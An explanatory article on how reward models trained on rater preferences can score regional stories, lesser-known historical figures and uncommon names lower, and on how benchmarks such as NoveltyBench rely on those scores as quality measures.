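# Cultural and Topical Bias in Reward Models Used as Quality Measures

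## How raters' choices become a quality score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on preference data, which records the output a rater chose from two or more for the same prompt. The technique was first used to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, then text summarizers, and is now a standard step in making chatbots. Reward models for image generators score a picture against the text that asked for it.

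The number takes little compute to produce, so researchers also use it as a quality score, a measure of how good an output is. But a reward model predicts the choices of a particular pool of raters. If most of them came from similar places, the number may be lower for content they know less well, such as a story set in a region they have never read about or an answer naming a historical figure few of them would recognise. Researchers have tested for this in text and images, with mixed results. Some scores follow the majority's taste, others reflect gaps in knowledge, and a few shift in no consistent direction.

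### From comparisons to a number

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI gathered about 33,000 prompts, written by its contractors or by customers using a test interface. For each prompt, language models generated between four and nine responses, and a rater ranked them from best to worst, which yielded between six and 36 pairs. OpenAI then took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the response the rater preferred gets the higher number as often as possible.

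A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the choices. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the chance that a rater picks $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Read in the other direction, the gap between two scores is the log odds of being chosen, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Training minimises the loss

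$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a gap of 2 adds only 0.13 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong direction adds 2.13, so the training effort goes into the mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried several alternatives to this loss and found that the plain version beat them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives it as the standard form.

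The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both changes neither the prediction nor the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine the differences between those responses' scores but not the overall level of the scores for that prompt.

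Suppose one prompt asks for a story set in Paris and another for a story set in Ouagadougou, and the stories score 4 and 2 on average. No rater ever chose between them, so reading the 2 as lower quality requires the further assumption that the network has put different prompts on a common scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly argues that if raters only compared poems with poems and code with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The usual normalisation does not solve this problem. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that human-written answers averaged zero, but one constant cannot put thousands of prompts on a common scale.

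The assumption has some basis, because a single network scores the responses to every prompt, and what it learns about clear writing on one prompt will carry over to others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that restricting raters to responses from the same prompt has no inherent advantage. But the restriction is common practice, and as long as it holds, the network has to extrapolate a common scale across prompts.

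Reward models extrapolate more than the formula suggests. Statisticians usually apply Bradley-Terry to contests where each player has many games. Sun and colleagues contrast the public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with ordinary preference data, where each response is typically compared with one other response, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. The reward model instead learns which features of a text go together with being chosen, and uses them to score texts no one has rated.

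The formula assumes that each response has one true value, the same for every rater. It also assumes that each rater adds a personal bias, and that the differences in bias behave like independent random draws. A taste shared by a whole group breaks the last assumption, because its members all lean the same way.

InstructGPT's reward model is classifier-based (also called "discriminative"), meaning that it outputs a single number directly. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict on the responses, often after some reasoning. If developers only prompt it for the task and do not train it, it is usually called an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that generative models often lagged behind classifiers at this task. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same preference data and got better results from the generative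 ones. Some systems have no separate reward model. The method of Rafailov and colleagues trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, and one can compute an implied score from how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response.

### Two groups, one score

Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A and choose it with probability 0.9, while the other 20% prefer B and choose it with probability 0.9. The chance that a rater drawn at random picks A is

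$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Given enough data, the reward model learns to score A above B by $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, about 1.05. A model trained on the minority alone would have scored B above A by $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2. The pooled model therefore ranks A and B in the wrong order for a fifth of the raters. It ranks them correctly for the rest, but with a smaller gap than their choices alone would produce.

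The gap is 1.05 whether 74% of people always pick A and 26% always pick B, or every person picks A 74% of the time, so we can't infer from it that two groups disagreed. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that once a dataset drops the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same percentages, so the true mixture can't be recovered from those percentages.

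In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine an assistant for American students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which makes it marginally more useful to most students but much less useful to those who need the money.

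They also prove that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the pooled scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. In their model, each rater picks whichever option he or she values more. The count therefore measures how often a response wins but not how much the outcome matters to raters, so a mild preference held by many can outweigh a strong one held by few.

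Cleaning the data can widen the gap further. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements of each pair of responses and kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the pair if even those three lay far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This is a sensible guard against careless work. In a simplified version, five raters vote on each pair and the majority's choice becomes the label. In the example above, A would then get about 89% of the labels, and the learned gap would rise from 1.05 to about 2.05, even though the raters' preferences had not changed.

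### Where the score goes

Reward models were originally used for training, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Best-of-N has a similar effect without further training. It generates N candidate responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Both uses compare responses to the same prompt, so it does no harm that the overall level of scores for each prompt is undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for training. However, both uses still lose the minority's preferences. If A and B are the two candidates, best-of-2 returns A to every user every time, although 26% of the raters' choices went to B.

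Developers also use reward models to filter data, which involves comparing scores across different prompts. Liu and colleagues drew on Magpie, a collection of machine-written conversations that another reward model, ArmoRM, had already scored. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs and of the coding pairs, and the top 10% of everything else. They noticed that ArmoRM often scored the responses of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those of Llama models with 70 billion. They suspected a bias and manually subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores. If ArmoRM had given low scores to stories from some part of the world, the same filter would have removed them, and the developers would have had no ranking of model sizes to alert them to the bias.

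Reward scores become quality scores in the full sense when benchmarks use them. A benchmark that ranks chatbots by their average reward score over many prompts relies on both the common scale and the rater pool. Less formal evaluations rely on both too. Ouyang and colleagues chose between versions of their models by reward score, and two of them held a contest to write the best introductory text for GPT-3, using the reward model to score the entries.

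### Who the raters are

Some information about the raters is available for some widely used preference datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an early and much-copied dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, came from 115 people. In several later datasets, most of the raters are models.

| Preference data | Who made the choices | What else is on record | Documented by |
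|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI | Over 96% English; usually one rater per comparison; a survey with 19 replies | Ouyang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115 people | English only; one rater per prompt; no record of who chose what | Zhang and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | English only | Wang and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | ArmoRM (59,539 pairs), people (13,930), GPT-4 (8,504) | Built from public datasets | Liu and colleagues |
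| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | A fifth of the samples in 13 languages other than English; specialists for science, code and languages | Wang and colleagues |

Only 17% of the raters who answered the InstructGPT survey were American, contrary to the common picture, while 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. These percentages deserve little weight because only 19 people replied, including about four each from the Philippines and Bangladesh. The raters' nationality is also a weaker guide than it seems to whose taste the scores follow, because OpenAI selected its contractors partly for how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project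 with a different pool of raters, surveyed 21 of them and found them more likely to be White and American.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model depended on the particular raters who trained it. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% in predicting the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the model did not depend much on individual quirks. But every group had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test cannot show how well the scores would predict the choices of people recruited elsewhere.

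ArmoRM supplied 73% of the labels in the Skywork data, so its raters' preferences passed indirectly into the model trained on that data. The dataset credits 13,930 pairs to people, but people rated the helpfulness of the responses in only 7,221 of them, about 9% of the full dataset. In the other 6,709, the labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses, and a fixed rule converts those labels into a preference.

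Beyond such cases, little is documented about who the raters are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's reports on its Gemini models say "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" consider diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity, but give no indication that this covered preference data. The reports also don't give the volume of human preference data or mention filtering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists "Who is completing the data?" among the field's open questions. Public datasets seldom provide more detail, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used the PRISM dataset because so few others pair choices with detailed information about the chooser. Even a well-documented rater pool can be unbalanced. In the part of PRISM that *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic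 Safety Alignment* (2026) tabulates, 892 of 1,303 raters (68.5%) are White. Newer datasets from wider rater pools record more about their raters.

### Four explanations for a low score

When a reward model gives unfamiliar content a low number, at least four different things may have happened.

1. The raters liked it less. They understood the response and preferred something else, and the score reports this correctly. Such differences are real. Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India responses that expressed different values, and found wide disagreement inside every one of the five countries. The mistake comes afterwards, when somebody reads "less popular with this pool" as "worse".

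2. The raters could not judge it. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, though some used a translation service to assess simple instructions in languages they did not speak. A rater who does not skip must choose on some basis. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Pure guessing would only shrink a gap. If half the raters toss a coin and the other half pick B with probability 0.9, B's lead falls from 2.2 to 0.85, but B still leads. To push a good response below its rival, the raters need a shared habit, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two: longer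 answers look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers win. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a default liking for familiar formats can fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the raters weighed the content.

3. The data held too few examples, and the model relies on surface features. Of the 59,539 Magpie pairs in the Skywork data, half are mathematics and 794, or 1.33%, are creative writing. Few of those are likely to take place in Burkina Faso. For such a story the network has to fall back on whatever went with being chosen elsewhere, and Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, cite length as a known case. The gap can lie in the responses as well as in the raters. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from current chatbots, 60 to 80% of the sets contained none that leaned towards traditional values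 or none that put economic and physical security first. Raters who would have preferred such a response had nothing to choose.

4. The response really is worse, because the model that wrote it knows the subject less well. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, an account of the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, describe degraded fluency, the wrong register and culturally inappropriate answers in languages other than English. They note that French made up 0.16% of the training text of Llama 2, a widely used open model. A story whose author knows little about its setting tends to be thin or to get the names wrong, and a competent reader from that place would mark it down too. In that case the reward model is right and the fault lies with the writer.

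Several of these four explanations can be true at once, and one can contribute to another. For example, when a conscientious rater skips an unfamiliar task, there is slightly less data. The explanations also call for different remedies. Recruiting raters who know the region helps if the original raters could not judge the story, but not if the story is badly written. A low score alone is consistent with all four explanations. Controlled comparisons, such as matched pairs of outputs that differ only in the country they name, are needed to start to rule out some of them.

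## NoveltyBench: scoring varied answers to creative and historical prompts

Language models often give much the same answer every time someone asks an open question. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure this problem and gives the example of GPT-4o, which answered "What's the best car to get in 2023?" with the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five separate attempts. A language model does well on the benchmark if its answers to one prompt are both different from each other and good, as judged by a reward model. If that reward model gives low scores to answers with unfamiliar settings or people, a language model that includes them gets less credit for its variety.

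### From ten answers to one number

NoveltyBench contains 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, all with many valid answers. The creative ones include "Tell me a riddle" and "Tell me a story in five sentences about a girl and her dog." The factual ones ask for any one item from a long list, as in "List a capital city in Africa." The paper's closest example to a history question is "Name one person who won the Fields Medal", a prize for mathematicians. The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected English prompts that allow many different answers, such as a request for a story about a wizard who travels back to the time of his own birth. Its labels matched human labels on 85% of a sample of 100 prompts.

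The language model being tested writes ten answers to each prompt without seeing its earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 1. Most commercial services use a lower default, so this setting gives the models a good opportunity to vary their answers.

A second program then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small language model called DeBERTa on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The paper reports its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. The program compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group and starts a new group if it finds no match. The final number of groups is the count of distinct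 answers.

The labelling step can hide regional variety before the reward model affects the result. Under the labelling rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. A story moved from Paris to Ouagadougou with the same plot might therefore count as a repeat, which scores zero however well written it is.

The quality scores come from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a classifier-based reward model trained mostly on pairs labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it was among the best on RewardBench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two responses. Its developer, Skywork, lists an overall score of 94.3, with separate scores for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. None of these categories covers creative writing or regional knowledge, so a high rank is weak evidence of skill at either. In July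 2025, the same developers wrote in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) that the best open reward models did poorly on most existing benchmarks and failed to capture the range of human preferences.

Raw rewards are hard to interpret. In Skywork's demonstration, this model gives the correct solution to an arithmetic problem about apples 0.56, while a smaller model in the same series gives it 13.69. Zhang and colleagues therefore converted the rewards to whole numbers from 1 to 10. They collected the rewards of 2,400 responses to MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions for chatbots, and set the conversion so that the distribution of converted rewards matched that of GPT-4's quality scores. For instance, if GPT-4 had given a 10 to a tenth of the responses, the highest tenth of the rewards would become 10s.

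GPT-4's judgements affect where the boundaries between scores lie, but they can't correct the reward model's ranking. If the reward model ranks a story set in Burkina Faso below one set in France, converting rewards to scores can at best give the two stories the same score. NoveltyBench applies the same boundaries to riddles, horses' names and capital cities, although GPT-4 scored none of these when Zhang and colleagues set the boundaries. The benchmark therefore relies on the assumption that rewards for different prompts share a common scale.

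### The utility formula

To combine variety and quality, Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who reads the answers one at a time. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability $p$, called the patience, and otherwise stops. Over $k$ answers, the cumulative utility is

$$U_k = w_1 n_1 u_1 + w_2 n_2 u_2 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k, \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{\,k-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the 1–10 score of the $i$-th answer, and $n_i$ is 1 if that answer starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to an earlier group. The weights $w_i$ shrink by the factor $p$ with each answer and add up to 1, so ten different answers that all score 10 give a utility of 10.

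Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8. With ten answers, the first carries 22% of the weight, the first three together more than half, and the tenth 3%. A model that gave one perfect answer and repeated it nine times would score 2.24.

Some of the best-known models of early 2025 did little better than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36 and GPT-4o 3.27, while the highest score among the 20 models was 4.63, from Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest. The reward model strongly influenced this ranking. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers, averaging 6.74 distinct ones out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81. Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 2.49 distinct answers and got 2.87. If the models had been ranked by distinct answers alone, the 1B model would have been far ahead of the 70B model. Its low scores may well be deserved, though, since a model with one billion parameters writes a lot of poor text.

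The comparison with people is less convincing. Eight of the researchers answered the 100 curated prompts and named seven different winners for the Fields Medal prompt. GPT-4o, in five attempts, named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. When the models were given their earlier answers and asked for a new one, they roughly matched the human writers in variety, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro surpassed them in utility. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher utility to the added variety, but if variety was about equal, the quality scores probably contributed too. The human answers in the paper are mostly bare names such as "Jumpy" or "Kunihiko Kodaira", while GPT-4o adds a sentence or two of explanation. A reward model that favors longer answers would give the human answers lower scores.

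### Two familiar answers against three varied ones

A hypothetical example shows how low scores for regional content could change the result. Three language models each write three stories about a girl and her dog. The weights for each model's three stories are 0.410, 0.328 and 0.262.

| Model | First story | Second story | Third story | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English farm, 8 | New York, 8 | Paris, 8 | 8.00 |
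| B | English farm, 8 | New York, 8 | English farm again, 0 | 5.90 |
| C | English farm, 8 | Burkina Faso, 4 | Kyrgyzstan, 4 | 5.64 |

Model B scores higher than model C, even though C produced three different stories and B only two. The same arithmetic applies to historical figures. Suppose the prompt is to name an important leader of the nineteenth century. Model B's answers are Napoleon, Lincoln and Napoleon again. Model C's are Napoleon, Moshoeshoe I, who founded the Basotho nation in southern Africa, and Samori Ture, who built an empire in West Africa. If the reward model scores the two African leaders at 4 and the others at 8, B again scores higher than C.

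To find where the order flips, let $x$ be the score of each regional answer. C beats B if its second and third answers together add more than B's second answer:

$$0.8x + 0.64x > 0.8 \times 8, \qquad \text{so} \quad x > \frac{6.4}{1.44} \approx 4.44$$

The benchmark uses whole-number scores on a ten-point scale, and a difference of one point decides which model appears better here. C loses with scores of 4 and wins with scores of 5, which give it a utility of 6.23.

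The order of the answers also matters. If B's repeat comes second instead of third, its utility falls to 5.38 and C wins even with scores of 4. Averaged over all orders, B gets 5.73 and C gets 5.33, and the tipping point rises slightly, to about 4.59. The effects of order largely average out over 1,100 prompts, but a consistent penalty for regional answers does not.

Another problem is that preference data do not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. That level affects the result here because repeats always count as zero, so each new answer adds more to the result when scores are higher overall. If the reward model had scored every answer in the example two points higher, B's two stories would score 10 each and give 7.38, while C's would score 10, 6 and 6 and give 7.64. C would then win, although the gap between familiar and regional stories would still be four points.

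We can't tell from this whether the 4s are fair. If model C knows little about Kyrgyzstan and has written a thin story, B deserves to win. But if the regional stories are as good as the others, the benchmark penalizes C for the kind of variety that Zhang and colleagues set out to encourage. There is less doubt about questions like the Fields Medal one, since every winner is an equally correct answer. But a model may get more details wrong when explaining a less famous winner, and a good reward model should lower the score for those errors.

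### Reward models as the measure of quality in later work

Researchers who try to make language models more varied have to show that the answers have not become worse, and several use a reward model to do so. *G2* (2025), which describes a method for guiding a model towards more varied answers, uses the average Skywork reward over all responses as its quality score and calls a drop of 0.28 points a quality penalty. This is correct if the reward model scores unusual answers as reliably as common ones. If it tends to score unusual answers too low, a method that produced more of them would show a penalty even when they were equally good. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports average NoveltyBench utility, based on scores from the same Skywork model, as a measure of quality alongside separate measures of diversity. However, utility in Zhang and colleagues' formula already includes variety, because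 repeats count as zero.

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) reports the most detailed later results. Its method tells a language model to write a random string first and use it to choose an answer. Misaki and Akiba compared this with raising the temperature to 1, using DeepSeek-R1 and eight answers to each curated prompt.

| Type of prompt | Temperature 1: distinct | Temperature 1: utility | Random string: distinct | Random string: utility |
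|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 5.25 | 6.20 | 5.90 | 6.44 |
| Names for characters and animals | 7.57 | 7.75 | 7.57 | 6.62 |
| Facts | 5.36 | 6.40 | 6.04 | 6.71 |
| Opinions | 5.04 | 4.92 | 5.87 | 4.35 |
| All curated prompts | 5.57 | 6.03 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

For creative writing and facts, the random string increased both variety and utility, so any penalty for less common answers was too small to cancel the gain. For opinions, variety rose but utility fell. For the naming prompts, the two methods produced the same number of distinct answers, but their utility differed by 1.13 points. The positions of the few repeats can explain only part of that difference, so the reward model must have scored the names from the random string lower.

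One possible reason is that the random string led to stranger names, which the reward model scored lower. Alternatively, the longer instructions may have changed how the answers were written up, or the names may have been worse. Misaki and Akiba did not test the cause, and the category appears from its averages to contain only seven prompts. The result is therefore consistent with a penalty for unfamiliar names but is not good evidence of one.

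Replacing the reward model can also change the results considerably. The version of *NoveltyBench* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, uses a smaller and newer Skywork model by default. GPT-4o mini gave 2.62 distinct answers in this version, almost the same as the original 2.65, but its utility was 3.55 instead of 3.11. The documentation attributes this difference to the reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' table, six other language models have utilities between those two values. A utility score therefore means little unless the reward model is named, and scores from different reward models should not be ranked together.

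*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses ArmoRM for the same purpose. Its training method, DivPO, collects many responses to a prompt and trains the model to prefer the most unusual high-reward response to the most ordinary low-reward one. An unusual response with a middling reward therefore cannot be the preferred example. When the rewards come from a reward model, lower scores for unfamiliar content would limit the variety that DivPO can teach.

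In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues prompt models to generate a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They use a simple rule to check the format of each output, and also report the average ArmoRM score of the correctly formatted outputs as their quality. It is unclear what that average measures, because the prompt gives no reason to prefer a birth in Paris to one in Ouagadougou. If ArmoRM scores one higher than the other, the difference does not reflect how well the model did the task.

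In the best case, DivPO made the personas 45.6% more diverse than a standard training method did, and their average ArmoRM score was higher. ArmoRM therefore does not seem to penalise uncommon names and cities heavily in general. However, the scores are averaged over 10,000 personas and not broken down by city, so the average could still hide lower scores for particular regions.

In the second experiment, a model must give exactly five keywords for a story with a given title. ArmoRM did not lower the scores of responses with the wrong number of words, so Lanchantin and colleagues set those scores to zero. They could find this fault by counting words, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a keyword from an unfamiliar place got a fair score.

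*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, a paper for ICLR 2026, relies less on raters by measuring originality as the share of short word sequences in an output that do not occur in the model's training text. It then takes the harmonic mean of originality and a quality score, which stays low if either is low. An output with 0.8 for originality and 0.2 for quality gets 0.32, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. The paper warns that non-expert judges may favour memorised text, a tendency that other researchers have tested directly. But the measure still needs a quality score, and one biased against an output would lower its combined score too.

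### Which historical figures language models name

A reward model can only score the answers it is given, and language models give a narrow range of answers to questions about famous people. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest poet?" in ten widely spoken languages. They combined 15 professions with five adjectives and asked each model each question five times in each language, collecting 11,250 responses. GPT-4o translated the questions and answers, and a program extracted the names.

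The responses contained 2,412 different names, but a few people dominated. In every profession, one person appeared in more than two thirds of the 750 responses. Alan Turing was in 96.4% of those about computer scientists and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. Shakespeare was the most frequent writer in all ten languages. Goethals and Rhue also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every name occurs equally often and approaches 1 if a single name accounts for nearly all mentions. It was above 0.70 for every profession and reached 0.88 for political figures.

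The language of the question made some difference. Gandhi was the most commonly named political figure in most languages, but Mao Zedong led in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. The poets and writers named varied more from language to language than the physicists or economists. Questions in Urdu produced 918 different names, against 520 in English. Some of that variety may be an artefact of translation and name extraction. For example, the published list of computer scientists has separate entries for "Tim Berners" and "Lee", with almost identical counts.

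Goethals and Rhue did not ask people the same questions, so they cannot say whether the models' answers are narrower than human opinion. More importantly, they studied what language models generate and did not use a reward model. The concentration on a few names could come from the training text alone, since Shakespeare appears there far more often than most poets. The concentration still matters indirectly for reward models, because preference data made from such responses would give raters few chances to choose a lesser-known figure.

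None of these studies compares the reward for a famous historical figure with the reward for an obscure one. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to factual prompts but report averages for each language model, and Misaki and Akiba report averages for each type of prompt. It is therefore plausible but untested that reward models give lower scores to answers about less familiar historical figures. The Fields Medal prompt would be convenient for testing this, because one could change only the winner's name in an answer and see whether the score changes.

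## Do raters and reward models prefer familiar text?

Reward models may give low scores to regional stories or obscure names because people like what they already know. If raters choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, a reward model trained on their choices will score conventional answers higher. Researchers call this familiarity bias or typicality bias. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) wrote it as a formula and estimated its size from preference data. They expected this bias because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and because people judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

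### Estimating the bias

The formula needs a number for how familiar a text is. Zhang and colleagues take it from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text but has had no training on preferences. Such a model assigns a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

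Here $r_{\text{true}}$ measures how well the response does the task, $\alpha$ is the weight on familiarity, and $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more probable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. On these pairs, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model that used the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) to predict which response was rated more helpful. They then repeated the fit on all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness ratings as a second input.

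| Base model | Pairs | Weight $\alpha$ | Win rate of a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 59% |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 64% |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 65% |

The standard errors are 0.07 or less, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that two equally correct responses can differ in quality, for example if one is clumsy or leaves out something useful. A base model may well assign the clumsy one a lower probability, and raters would be right to call it less helpful. Some of the estimated weight may therefore reflect good writing. Correctness is also a poor measure of quality for fiction, where there is usually no correct answer.

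A second test used five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases, against 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues did not match these pairs on quality. Two of the four datasets, UltraFeedback and Skywork's, also have mostly machine-made labels, so they provide little evidence about human taste.

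### How the bias narrows a model's answers

Suppose developers train a chatbot on this reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the base model. The effect follows in four steps.

1. The best possible chatbot under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.
2. The familiarity part of the reward contributes $e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise is the same for every response to the prompt and drops out.
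3. Multiplying the two powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

4. Among equally good responses the last factor is constant, so only $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$ matters. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which raises the share of the most common responses.

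For example, suppose a base model answers "List a capital city in Africa" with Nairobi 60% of the time, Cairo 30% and Ouagadougou 10%. All three are correct. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and after training the shares are 78%, 20% and 2%. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, Ouagadougou falls to 0.4%. Even a slight bias can have a large effect if the penalty for drifting from the base model is small.

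We can't use the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 in this formula to predict the size of the effect, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the fit used the average per token. For a 200-token response, the first is 200 times the second. The estimates support only the direction of the effect.

Collecting more preference data of the same kind would not correct the raters' bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve that bias. It also found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can leave the model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

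Repetition can also have causes other than rater preference. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 language models to study names such as Elara and Elias, which are far more frequent in machine-written fiction than in human writing. They cite raters' taste for the familiar as a cause but do not test it. They also cite research that traced a recurring pattern involving Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data. The model could have learned the pattern from those stories without any rater preferring it.

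### Word frequency and reward scores

Those estimates concern raters. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten reward models directly, including ArmoRM and the Skywork model that NoveltyBench uses. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this for the "best" and "worst" thing ever, then checked whether more frequent English words got higher scores.

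| Question | Models with higher scores for common words | The same, after controlling for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

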